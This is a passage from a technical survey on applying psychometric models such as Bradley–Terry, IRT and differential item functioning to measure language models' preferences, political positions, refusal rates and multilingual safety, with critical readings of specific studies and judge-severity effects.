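Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of these probabilities. Comparing responses to the same prompt therefore cannot show whether a good poem deserves a higher reward than a good medical answer.

The formula also treats all annotators as a single chooser. If 75% of them pick response A, the fitted gap is 1.10, whether every annotator leans mildly towards A or three quarters always choose it and the rest never do.

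### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or a different number in another, and fitted utilities to the answers with Thurstone's model. They used these utilities to calculate exchange rates between lives in different countries, and reported that GPT-4o's utilities weighted some nationalities far above others.

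Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight language models choose between pairs drawn from 200 films, with 20,000 comparisons per model, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each one's choices. Every language model favoured films that critics admire but few people have seen over commercial hits that critics ignore. They chose the acclaimed films in 66% to 88% of these comparisons, and the larger model from each developer favoured them more strongly than the smaller one.

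Jee and Shaw set criteria for reliability before the analysis, and the models met them. Rankings from repeated runs correlated at 0.83 or more. Asking which film the model "prefers", "likes more" or finds "closer to your taste" gave rankings that correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.88. But asking which film it would recommend to a general audience gave rankings that correlated with these at only about 0.3. The fitted strengths therefore describe answers to questions about taste and would be a poor guide to what the models recommend.

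The strengths are also not degrees of preference. The team ran the models at a temperature of 0, the setting with the least randomness, and three of them gave the same answer every time it repeated a pair. For these models, a fitted probability of 0.7 can't mean that the model picks the film seven times in ten. It reflects how well a single ranking predicts the model's choices across different pairs. Choices went in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A) in 4% to 13% of triples, less often than the 16% to 20% implied by the fitted strengths.

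Even a perfectly stable ranking shows only relative preferences. Jee and Shaw point out that the model may choose the acclaimed film over the hit because it likes the acclaimed film or because it dislikes the hit. The Bradley–Terry scale has no natural zero, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Linking separate sets of comparisons

If a model compares films only with films and books only with books, the two sets of strengths have unrelated zero points and possibly different units. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for search engines in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. There, a language model judges which documents best answer a query. The model's comparisons rank the documents for one query in fine detail but don't show whether the best document for a hard query is any good.

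Their solution is to ask the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, from whether its topic is relevant to whether it treats the topic in depth. These criteria act as items in a 2PL, with difficulties and discriminations that all queries share. For each query j, the method estimates a stretch τ and a shift α that turn a document's Bradley–Terry score λ into a position on the common scale:

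θ = τⱼλ + αⱼ.

Suppose two queries each have one document at λ = 1 and another at λ = −1. Most documents for the first query satisfy several criteria, so its shift is 1.5, while few documents for the second satisfy any, so its shift is −2. With τ = 1 for both, the worse document for the first query is at 0.5 and the better document for the second is at −1. The criterion "directly answers the question" has a difficulty of 0.71 and a discrimination of 1.16, so the two documents satisfy it with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.12, although the comparisons alone would have ranked the second document higher.

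Since τ is positive, the order within each query never changes. The stretch matters in practice because it varied about threefold between queries. Schmidt and colleagues checked the results against 7,080 grades from 46 people who saw none of the scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795.

The same approach could link sets of a model's own preferences. For every option, an evaluator could ask, "Would you choose this over doing nothing?" and use the answers to set a common zero point. This works only if the shared questions mean the same thing in every set. The meaning of "treats the topic in depth" is fairly stable across queries, but "acceptable" may imply a different standard for a film than for a medical decision.

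### How votes become positions

Political scientists put the chooser back into the model. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) describes their standard method as an application of IRT to legislators' votes. Each legislator has a preferred position θ, a "yea" leads to a policy at ζ and a "nay" to a policy at ψ. *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) writes the utility of each vote as minus the squared distance from θ to its policy, plus random error. Subtracting one utility from the other gives, apart from the error,

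−(θ − ζ)² + (θ − ψ)² = 2(ζ − ψ)(θ − (ζ + ψ)/2).

If the difference between the errors follows a logistic distribution, the model is a 2PL with a = 2(ζ − ψ) and b halfway between the two policies. For ζ = 1 and ψ = 0, a legislator at 0.5 is equally likely to vote either way, and one at 1 votes yea with probability 0.73. A negative discrimination means only that the bill moves policy to the left, whereas on an ability test it usually means the item is faulty.

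The θ² terms cancel, so a one-sided curve is enough even though every legislator has an ideal point. Agreement with a single statement may need the two-sided models described earlier, because there is no second policy to compare the statement with.

### Refusing to answer, then taking a side

Language models often decline to take a political position, whereas legislators usually vote. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, therefore analysed refusals and opinions in separate stages. They wrote 105 statements about economic and social issues in the United States, which eight experts and peers reviewed. To get models with known positions, they fine-tuned (further trained) one version each of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.2-1B on liberal texts and another version of each on conservative texts.

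The four trained versions and the two originals each gave 105 free-form responses to every statement. Another language model sorted the 630 responses per statement into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". These are the average rates of refusal.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.55% | 55.02% |
| Trained on liberal texts | 0.42% | 3.54% |
| Trained on conservative texts | 1.66% | 12.56% |

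The first stage fits a 2PL in which refusing counts as the scored response, so a high θ means a model often declines. The second stage uses only the answers that took a side and fits the generalised partial credit model, which extends the 2PL to ordered categories. The odds of each category against the one below it are e^(a(θ − b)), with a separate threshold b for each step. For example, with a = 1 and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1, a model at θ = 0.5 gives the four answers with probabilities 0.06, 0.26, 0.43 and 0.26. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" can take a larger change in θ than moving from "disagree" to "agree".

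Both original models scored between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are less ideological than earlier studies suggested and mostly avoid ideological topics.

The high refusal rates are good evidence that these two models, which are now old, avoid taking sides, but the evidence that they are balanced is weaker. Each original model scored between two versions trained to be partisan, which shows that it is less extreme than those versions but not that it is in the political centre. The second-stage estimate for GPT-3.5 also rests on the 7% of its responses that took a side, or about eight statements per run. If it mainly answered statements that it treated as uncontroversial, its lean on the others is unknown.

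The 630 responses to each of the 105 statements also come from only six models, each repeated 105 times. They meet the team's target of at least five respondents per item only if each repetition counts as a separate respondent. The item parameters therefore mostly describe the differences between these particular liberal and conservative versions.

A refusal need not come from safety training either. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to answer 126 political questions as themselves, as a liberal and as a conservative. Llama often refused to play the conservative, while Gemma rarely did. Gemma also had far more internal features that responded to the political statements, and switching off 71 of these features made Gemma refuse much more often. So a model can refuse because it lacks the ability to argue a position, but the experiment on Gemma doesn't establish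 that this is why Llama refuses.

Kabir estimated the models' positions with multidimensional IRT, using a method developed for legislators' votes. *Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT*, Kabir's description of the software, reports that on the main dimension its estimates have a correlation of 0.98 with DW-NOMINATE, the standard measure of legislators' positions. This suggests that the software can recover positions from votes, but it is not evidence that the estimates for language models are correct, since the models have no voting record to check against.

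A high correlation across all senators can come largely from distinguishing Democrats from Republicans. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023), scores from ChatGPT's pairwise comparisons of US senators correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, but at only 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

### The same models as legislators, judges and voters

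Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed 43 models on the same scales as people. The team had the models vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, rule on 1,749 Supreme Court cases as justices, and answer 46 survey questions as voters. It used a different scaling method for each role, including a one-dimensional IRT model for the justices.

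Most models fell between the parties on the main dimension when acting as legislators, but all of them were on the Democratic side when acting as voters, and some were more liberal than the average strong Democrat. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the reverse pattern. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as positions that a model expresses in a role, and do not claim that it has one underlying ideology.

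These results seem to conflict with those of Wachter and colleagues because the two teams asked for different kinds of answers. Aldahoul and colleagues told the models to reply with a single word, such as "Support" or "Oppose", while Wachter and colleagues allowed open answers and counted refusals. A model can decline to discuss abortion when it is free to do so and still give consistently liberal answers when it has to pick a side. Its liberal lean matters more than its refusals in software that requires a one-word verdict, but less for a user who asks an open question.

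To find out where the lean comes from, Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after post-training. The models were mostly near the political centre before post-training, and all three were close to strong Democrats afterwards. Post-training probably shifted their political preferences, but it may also have made their answers depend more on what the questions say, which could explain part of the change. A model that reacts to superficial wording would give a mix of liberal and conservative answers, which would also place it near the centre.

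The team also measured how consistent the models are by coding each answer as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and calculating the variance. The models averaged 0.60, about the same as strong partisans, while the median voter had 0.79. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to 82% of answers falling on the same side, and 0.79 corresponds to 73%.

Their second measure of inconsistency, the inverse of the standard error of θ in a 2PL model, doesn't work. The standard error depends mainly on how close θ is to the difficulties of the items, so it would be small for a moderate voter and large for an extreme one, however erratic their answers were. That alone could explain why the measure was lower for strong partisans (4.5) than for the median voter (5.6).

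### Signatures of a developer

If post-training shapes opinions, models from the same developer might share them. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) raised this possibility for political views. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) looked for a broader range of shared tendencies in 18 models from six developers.

Each item is a short scene with a blank that the model fills from five options, ordered from least to most of some tendency. The scene also has three blanks unrelated to the tendency, to disguise the item's purpose. Of the 18 scales, 14 have a fault at one end, such as sycophancy (deferring to people at the expense of accuracy) or false balance (treating a weak case as equal to a strong one). The other four measure leanings on matters such as economic inequality, where neither end is correct.

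Bosnjakovic ranked the five developers with complete coverage on each of the 14 fault scales. The rankings agreed fairly well, with a Kendall's W of 0.527, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Anthropic was best or second best on 13 scales, and Meta was worst on ten. Across three of the opinion scales, W was 0.289, which is indistinguishable from chance. Bosnjakovic concludes that developers differ consistently in how well their models avoid faults but not in ideology.

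Three scales are too few to support the second half of that conclusion. The test statistic is W times the number of scales times one less than the number of developers. Even if W had also been 0.527 on the three opinion scales, the p-value would have been about 0.18.

The 14 fault scales also overlap, since five measure kinds of sycophancy and two are versions of the same false-balance scale. Meta's rank depends heavily on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 2.23 on false balance. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model scored 1.34, better than all three Anthropic models. Without the small model, Meta would rise from fifth to third on that scale. Part of the apparent difference between developers may therefore reflect which sizes of model the study included.

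The study refers to psychometrics but does not fit an IRT model. It averages the five-point scores, so it does not estimate difficulty or discrimination, or check that the items on a scale measure one trait. Its results are best treated as a reason to test particular models. Bosnjakovic likewise advises against using a developer's average in place of a measurement of the model in use.

### Whether an answer expresses a preference

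All these methods produce a scale from any set of answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether five models' answers stay stable under changes that should not matter. They reversed the order of the options in an international opinion survey, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. The average answer often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

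In a second experiment, the models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues then retested the finding about the value of lives by giving GPT-4o every pair of 11 countries in both orders. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in 100% of comparisons.

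This undermines the claim that GPT-4o has a strong bias, but it does not quite show that the model is indifferent. If it were, it should have chosen each country equally often when forced to pick, once the order was balanced, and it did not. GPT-4o may have a preference too weak to show when a neutral answer is available, or it may give "no preference" as a stock reply to any question about the worth of lives. Offering it ten lives in one country against eleven in another, with a neutral answer allowed, would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that values all lives equally should choose the eleven, while one giving a stock reply would stay neutral.

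Instability also varies with the question and the kind of change. Jee and Shaw's film rankings changed little under rewording. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their survey prompts and found an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For a model that supports half of the policies, this means about 15% of its answers change. They call the positions "essentially invariant", which overstates the stability of single answers but is more reasonable for an average over dozens of them. The kappa figure also excludes ten of the 43 models, which declined to take a side on more than half of the questions under at least one wording.

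Khan and colleagues also compare shifts with the differences between national averages, which are small. A shift larger than those differences rules out saying that a model's preferences resemble one country's and not another's, but it may still be too small to hide a large difference between two models. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may be stable in particular settings and that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid.

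### Unstable human preferences

The human choices used to train reward models have similar problems. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

In PRISM, a set of human ratings of AI responses, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as errors such as misreading the task. The remaining case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion. These shares apply only to the inconsistent cases.

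PluriHarms asked people to rate how harmful prompts were, and compared ratings of prompts that meant the same but used different words. The two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift that filtering causes, but if both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

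It isn't clear that the filtered verdicts are better. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so selecting for consistency may partly select for people who consider everything harmful. Consistency would then be associated with high ratings even if the stricter annotators had no clearer opinions than the rest. Separating clear opinions from strictness requires estimating each rater's severity as well as their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

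The paper discusses several replies from defenders of current practice. One is that random errors average out over many annotators, which is true if the errors are equally likely in either direction, but not if everyone responds to the same misleading wording. Another is that the inconsistencies come from ordinary carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that they persist among people who pass attention checks and that they depend on the content.

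The most serious reply is that a richer Bradley–Terry model could give each annotator a separate level of noise:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(kₐ(r₁ − r₂)).

Someone with kₐ = 0 chooses at random and does not affect the estimated rewards, so the formula can in principle discount a person with no opinions. When the reward gap is 1.10, someone with kₐ = 1 chooses the better response 75% of the time, and someone with kₐ = 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. But most people have opinions on some questions and not on others, which a single k per person cannot capture. A single k also cannot correct a consistent bias, such as a habit of preferring longer responses.

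Repeating some comparisons would reveal much of this instability, and this is easier with language models than with people because the models don't retain their earlier answers. But repetition cannot show that annotators interpret the question differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive", both will pass every consistency test, and their disagreement will look like a difference in preferences even though they are answering different questions.

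## Whether a question measures the same thing across models, languages and judges

A test item or a question put to annotators may work differently for different respondents. A prompt may be harder to refuse in Bengali than in English, or for one developer's models than for another's, even when the models are equally cautious overall. Scores then can't be compared across those languages or developers.

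A test has measurement invariance if models with the same θ have the same chance of passing each item, whichever group they belong to. The groups can be developers, languages, people and models, or versions of a model before and after safety training. Sühr, Dorner, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, call invariance a necessary condition for comparing populations. They also mention weaker forms, such as one that requires only equal loadings, which are factor analysis's counterpart to discriminations. Even this weaker form can fail between language models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), the number of items with different loadings ranged from 0 to 23, depending on the pair of models and the information they had received.

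Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance on a single item, where groups pass the item at different rates even when matched on θ. Groups can differ in average safety without DIF. Suppose developer X has 10 models at θ = −1 and 30 at θ = 1, while developer Y has 30 at θ = −1 and 10 at θ = 1. Both items below have discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, except that item 2 has difficulty −1 for Y's models.

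| Item | Developer | Chance of passing at θ = −1 | Chance of passing at θ = 1 | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 0.27 | 0.73 | 62% |
| 1 | Y | 0.27 | 0.73 | 38% |
| 2 | X | 0.27 | 0.73 | 62% |
| 2 | Y | 0.50 | 0.88 | 60% |

The pass rates on item 1 differ greatly only because X has more models with a high θ, so item 1 has no DIF. Item 2 has DIF because Y's models pass it more often than X's models with the same θ, even though the overall pass rates are almost equal.

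The Mantel–Haenszel test looks for DIF by sorting models into bands of similar θ and comparing the groups within each band. Let A and B be the numbers of X's models in a band that pass and fail, C and D the same numbers for Y, and N the total. The combined odds ratio is

Σ(AD / N) / Σ(BC / N).

With the expected numbers from the table, this odds ratio is 1 for item 1 and 0.37 for item 2. The natural logarithm of 0.37 is −1, which is the difference in difficulty. Without matching, the odds ratios would be 2.56 and 1.09, so the wrong item, item 1, would look suspicious.

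### Two developers on HarmBench

Stewart and colleagues applied this test to HarmBench, where they had already found more than one trait. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models; the two groups had similar average pass rates (86.6% and 88.9%). To set a strict threshold, they simulated 5,000 response matrices without DIF, recorded the largest item statistic in each, and used the 95th percentile of these values. They checked the results with a logistic regression, which needs no bands.

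| Score used for matching | Items flagged by Mantel–Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One score for all 398 items | 13 | 17 |
| A score for each of three request types | 1 | 2 |
| A score for each of seven harm topics | 2 | 5 |

Most of the flags disappear when models are matched by request type (direct requests, requests with context, and copyright). One explanation is that the single score matches models that behave differently. Two models can have the same total even though one refuses more copyright requests and the other refuses more of the rest, so they will differ on many individual items.

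The team also compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones. Closed models passed 77.6% of the items and open models 50.7%, yet no item crossed the strict threshold under any of the three kinds of matching. As with item 1 above, a large difference in averages can occur without DIF.

The drop from 13 flags to 1 does not prove that the developers' models behave alike. Suppose Anthropic had made its models one logit more likely to refuse every copyright request. Many of the 100 copyright items would show DIF after matching on the single score, but none would after matching on a copyright score, because that score comes from the same items and would be higher for Anthropic's models. The developers' models would still differ, but this would count as a difference in θ rather than as DIF. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their matching can absorb differences in this way.

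The strict threshold also misses smaller differences. With a separate 5% threshold for each item, chance would flag about 20 of the 398 items. At that threshold, the Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 94 with the single score and 50 with the three scores. With 32 models, only a very large difference can cross the strict threshold. For example, if 18 of the 21 OpenAI models and 10 of the 11 Anthropic models pass an item, the log odds ratio has a standard error of about 1.2.

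On the other hand, 13 may be too many. Models from one developer share training methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would. The single score also probably comes from the one-trait 2PL, which fit these responses badly, so its estimates of θ may be too poor to use for matching.

Capability benchmarks offer far more models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used responses from thousands of models to five benchmarks. They kept the half of each benchmark's items with the least DIF between model families such as Qwen and Llama, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty, and rescored the models. The overall rankings hardly changed, with Kendall correlations of at least 0.90. But many pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of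 each other swapped places. On MMLU-Pro, 47.1% of these pairs swapped, compared with 18.5% for a typical random half of the items. Three other benchmarks gave similar results, while the fifth, WinoGrande, showed no more swaps than random halves did.

No family gained consistently from the rescoring. On the four affected benchmarks, close pairs within one family also swapped places about ten percentage points more often than with random halves, so family differences explain only part of the effect. DIF therefore seems to matter little for a broad ranking, but a lead of less than a point may depend on which items the benchmark includes.

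### Separating models, prompts and languages

Languages allow a cleaner comparison than developers because the same model can answer the same prompt in each one. Zhang and colleagues extended the 2PL to several languages:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

| Term | Varies by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | General safety |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language |
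| β | Prompt | Difficulty in English |
| γ | Language | General difficulty of the language |
| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
| α | Prompt | Discrimination |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. In other languages, τ measures DIF. For example, a model with θ = 1 has a 0.88 probability of responding safely to an English prompt with α = 2 and β = 0. If δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.3 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(2 × 0.5) = 0.73. If the prompt also has a τ of 1, the probability falls to 0.27.

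γ and τ can't be separated using the responses alone, because adding 0.5 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from τ for every Swahili prompt leaves every prediction the same. The usual solution is to choose anchor items, which the analyst assumes work the same way in all groups. If τ is zero for the anchors, any general change in their difficulty must come from γ.

The team chose 40 anchors from the 315 prompts in MultiJail. They first excluded prompts that models handled safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. For the rest, they calculated Lord's χ², which measures how far a prompt's estimated parameters in another language differ from those in English, and kept the 40 with the lowest average χ². A tight prior holds τ close to zero for these anchors. The other prompts have a horseshoe prior, which pulls most values of τ almost to zero but, unlike a normal prior, leaves a few large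 ones nearly unchanged.

This way of choosing anchors is partly circular, because comparing parameters across languages already requires a common scale. The team therefore tested it on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had DIF. The table shows the percentage of chosen anchors that had DIF and so should not have been chosen.

| Prompts with DIF | Equal numbers harder and easier | Realistic mix | All harder |
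|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

When half of the prompts became harder by the same amount, the method did worse than choosing at random. No method could do well in this case from the responses alone, because they cannot show whether one half became harder or the other half easier. The method did better on the realistic mix, but that mix uses the team's own estimates of τ, which depend on the original anchors. Non-IRT tests on the real data also found less DIF in the anchors than in other prompts, but they did find some. One of these tests found that the average anchor's discrimination changed in three of the nine other languages.

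Anchors also cannot separate γ from δ. If we add 0.5 to γ for Swahili and to every model's δ in Swahili, the changes cancel out. The priors alone determine whether the estimates show Swahili as a harder language or all the models as less safe in it. This does not affect comparisons of δ between models in the same language.

The formula also gives a prompt the same discrimination in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give a reason to doubt this. They fitted separate IRT models for each language to about 100 models' answers on two translated ability tests. On MGSM, a mathematics test in 11 languages, agreement between languages (Kendall's W) was 0.53 for the 2PL difficulties but only 0.19 for the discriminations.

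Even the difficulties often changed in translation. After adjusting for the overall difference between languages, Dhar and colleagues found that difficulty differed significantly from English for 48.3% of the MGSM items they tested and 31.8% of the items from Global MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They selected their anchors from the same data, so these percentages depend on that choice. Still, if arithmetic questions change this much, there is little reason to expect requests full of slang and local references to change less.

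### Less safe in English

The 61 configurations gave 1.9 million responses to MultiJail across its ten languages. Earlier research had found that models were less safe in low-resource languages, which have little training text. But for 22 of the configurations, English was the least safe language. These were the 16 Grok configurations, the four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. When only one configuration per model was counted, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models.

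The reversal also appears in the raw rates, so it does not depend on the IRT model. Grok's responses were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The reversal appeared again on XSafety, for 22 of 53 configurations.

A model might seem safe in Bengali because it does not understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's responses in English and three low-resource languages and found that it had not understood the request in 2.2% of cases. Correcting for this changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. The judge, GPT-5.2, could also be worse at recognising harm in Bengali, but it would have to miss about 44% of the unsafe responses to account for the whole gap. A judge that is weaker in low-resource languages should also make other developers' models look safer in them, yet GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. The reversal is therefore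 probably real for these models, although its cause is unknown.

The estimates of τ are useful for finding faulty prompts. One English prompt asks how to hot-wire a car, but its Bengali translation asks how to warm one. In Bengali, this prompt had a τ of 8.2, and the judge marked 57% of the responses unsafe even though the translated request is harmless. Native speakers helped the team identify six severe mistranslations among the prompts with extreme values of τ. Across all prompts, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

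The team also reports that large gaps are concentrated in physical harms such as theft and weapons. For theft, this pattern comes almost entirely from the prompt about the car. Among the 100 largest values of τ, the 18 for theft average 4.02, the highest of any category. The car prompt accounts for at least eight of them, each in a different language. Without those eight, the average for theft is about 2.1, slightly below the 2.17 for discrimination. Since τ measures the difference from English, the car prompt's large τ in so many languages may mean that models refuse it unusually readily in English, perhaps because the word "hot-wire" triggers refusals.

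To test the multilingual 2PL's predictions, the team hid part of the data in three ways. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Hidden data | Full 2PL | Without τ | Average for same prompt and language | Average for same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of responses | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.701 |
| One language at a time | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
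| One developer at a time | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 | 0.500 |

The first row is good evidence for τ, because including it improved predictions of individual responses. The second row is less impressive than it looks, because an average for the same prompt and language is useless when the whole language is missing. The comparison also omits the obvious alternative of combining each model's average with the prompt's average in the other languages. τ cannot help in an unseen language, since its value there is unknown. When a developer was missing, the simple average did better. The 2PL's main advantage is its estimate of each model's θ, and it had no responses from that developer's models from which to estimate it.

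### Adding the judge

All the analyses above treat the judge's score as the response. To separate the two, we can add a term ρ for the judge's severity. With pass and fail as the only scores, the Rasch model becomes

P(pass) = σ(θ − b − ρ).

This is a simple case of the many-facet Rasch model, which also handles rating scales with several levels. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) distinguishes severity from centrality, a rater's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. A rater with high centrality gives good and bad responses more similar scores.

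Suppose model A has θ = 1, model B has θ = 0.5, and a prompt has difficulty 0. These are their chances of passing with three different judges.

| Judge | ρ | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Demands a lot before calling a response safe | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Demands a lot before calling a response harmful | −1 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The second judge makes models look less safe and the third makes them look safer, though either could be called strict. If the second judge scores A and the third scores B, B appears much safer (0.82 compared with 0.50), although A is the safer model. An analysis without ρ would put A at 0 and B at 1.5.

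If one judge scores every response with constant severity, that severity shifts all the models equally and doesn't change their order. But differences in severity can distort comparisons between results from different judges, or from one judge whose instructions have changed. Correcting for this requires both judges, or both versions of the judge, to score some of the same responses, because otherwise a harsh judge can't be distinguished from an unsafe model.

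Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried such a correction on 15 people's ratings of news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. After the correction, summaries from two models trained with human feedback ranked above those written by people. But the researchers fitted each source separately because a joint fit did not work, so the scales were not linked and each rater's estimated severity could change from one source to the next. The new ranking is therefore not reliable, although some raters were clearly harsher than others.

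Zhang and colleagues rescored the safety of three configurations' responses with two other judges. The shifts below are changes in the log-odds of an unsafe verdict compared with GPT-5.2, calculated from the percentages Zhang and colleagues report.

| Configuration | Unsafe with GPT-5.2 | With Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Shift | With Gemini 2.5 Pro | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 28–29% | 32.7% | +0.18 | 27.0% | −0.05 |
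| GPT-4o mini | 6–7% | 9.7% | +0.42 | 7.8% | +0.20 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 3% | 3.6% | +0.25 | 2.0% | −0.37 |

All three judges ranked the configurations in the same order. Claude was harsher than GPT-5.2 on all three configurations, but Gemini was harsher than GPT-5.2 on one and more lenient on two, so a single severity for each judge would not describe these results well. GPT-4o mini had the largest upward shift with both alternative judges. This would be consistent with GPT-5.2 being lenient towards a model from its own developer, but three configurations are too few to establish that.

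A test for DIF would be unlikely to reveal such leniency. If a judge favours one developer's models equally on every item, those models' estimated θ rises, and comparing them with other models at the same θ then hides the bias. Finding it requires a second judge or human ratings.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared language models with human raters directly. They had nine models answer ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, from how respectful the comment was to whether it called for genocide. Thousands of people had already rated comments from the same collection, so the models' severities could be placed on the human scale. All nine models were readier to flag hateful content than the median person. (In that study, a "severe" rater is one who flags less, as with the third judge above.)

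The models' severity also depended on the question. Of the 90 combinations of model and question, 30 differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but most were less likely than expected to label a comment as dehumanising or as a call for violence. A safety judge's severity might likewise depend on whether it is asked if a response is "harmful" or if it contains usable instructions.

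Reversing the order of the ten questions had a significant effect on four models. Their odds of choosing a more hateful rating over the one below it fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84, or 0.27 to 0.61 logits. For comparison, switching judges moved the safety results above by 0.05 to 0.42 logits. Judging hate speech is a different task, but this suggests evaluators should treat a change in a judge's instructions as seriously as a change of judge.

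### Questions that people and models find hard

Measurement invariance also matters when people and models take the same test. Lalor and colleagues placed a neural network on a scale calibrated on human workers' responses, which makes sense only if the items worked the same way for both.

He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Alignment*, proposed a way to measure whether the same questions are hard for people and language models. They fit the Rasch model separately to a group of people and to a group of simulated test-takers produced by language models, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of item difficulties. This correlation, which they call "psychometric alignment", can be high even if one group is much better at the test.

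Comparing total scores would not reveal differential item functioning (DIF). When researchers shuffled each student's answers on a mathematics test, every student kept the same score, but the correlation between the original and shuffled item difficulties was only 0.07. In simulations with 50 items and 200 test-takers per group, the correlation was about 0.95 without DIF, 0.81 when DIF affected ten items and 0.37 when it affected all 50.

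The team then had language models answer as a persona, such as an 11-year-old student. The table compares the best result on each test with the correlation between separate groups of people, which serves as a ceiling.

| Test | People with people | People with models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, mostly ages 11–12 | 0.93 | 0.58 | Llama-8B and GPT-3.5 |
| Young children's vocabulary | 0.97 | 0.61 | Llama-70B |
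| Spanish vocabulary in a language app | 0.74 | 0.43 | Llama-8B |

Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. With the same prompt on the mathematics test, Llama-8B reached 0.58 and GPT-4 reached 0.20. These models are now old, and the result concerns how well they imitate people, so we can infer little from it about whether newer models would do better. But it shows that the questions on a test that works well for students can fall in quite a different order for models.

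"Alignment" here means resemblance to a human population, including its mistakes. A model that simulates an 11-year-old should fail the questions that 11-year-olds usually fail. Safety evaluation instead compares responses with a chosen standard, and a model does not become safer by failing where people fail. The correlation also ignores the overall level of performance. It could be close to 1 even if models complied with far more harmful requests than people would, as long as the same requests were relatively hard for both to refuse. The correlation could not be calculated for a group of models that refused every harmful request, because their responses would not show which requests were harder to refuse.

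## Testing whether safety training worked

Comparing a model before and after safety training is also a comparison between two groups. If the pass rate is higher afterwards, the model may have become more cautious in general, memorised requests that appeared in its training data, or started to refuse almost everything.

### A before-and-after design

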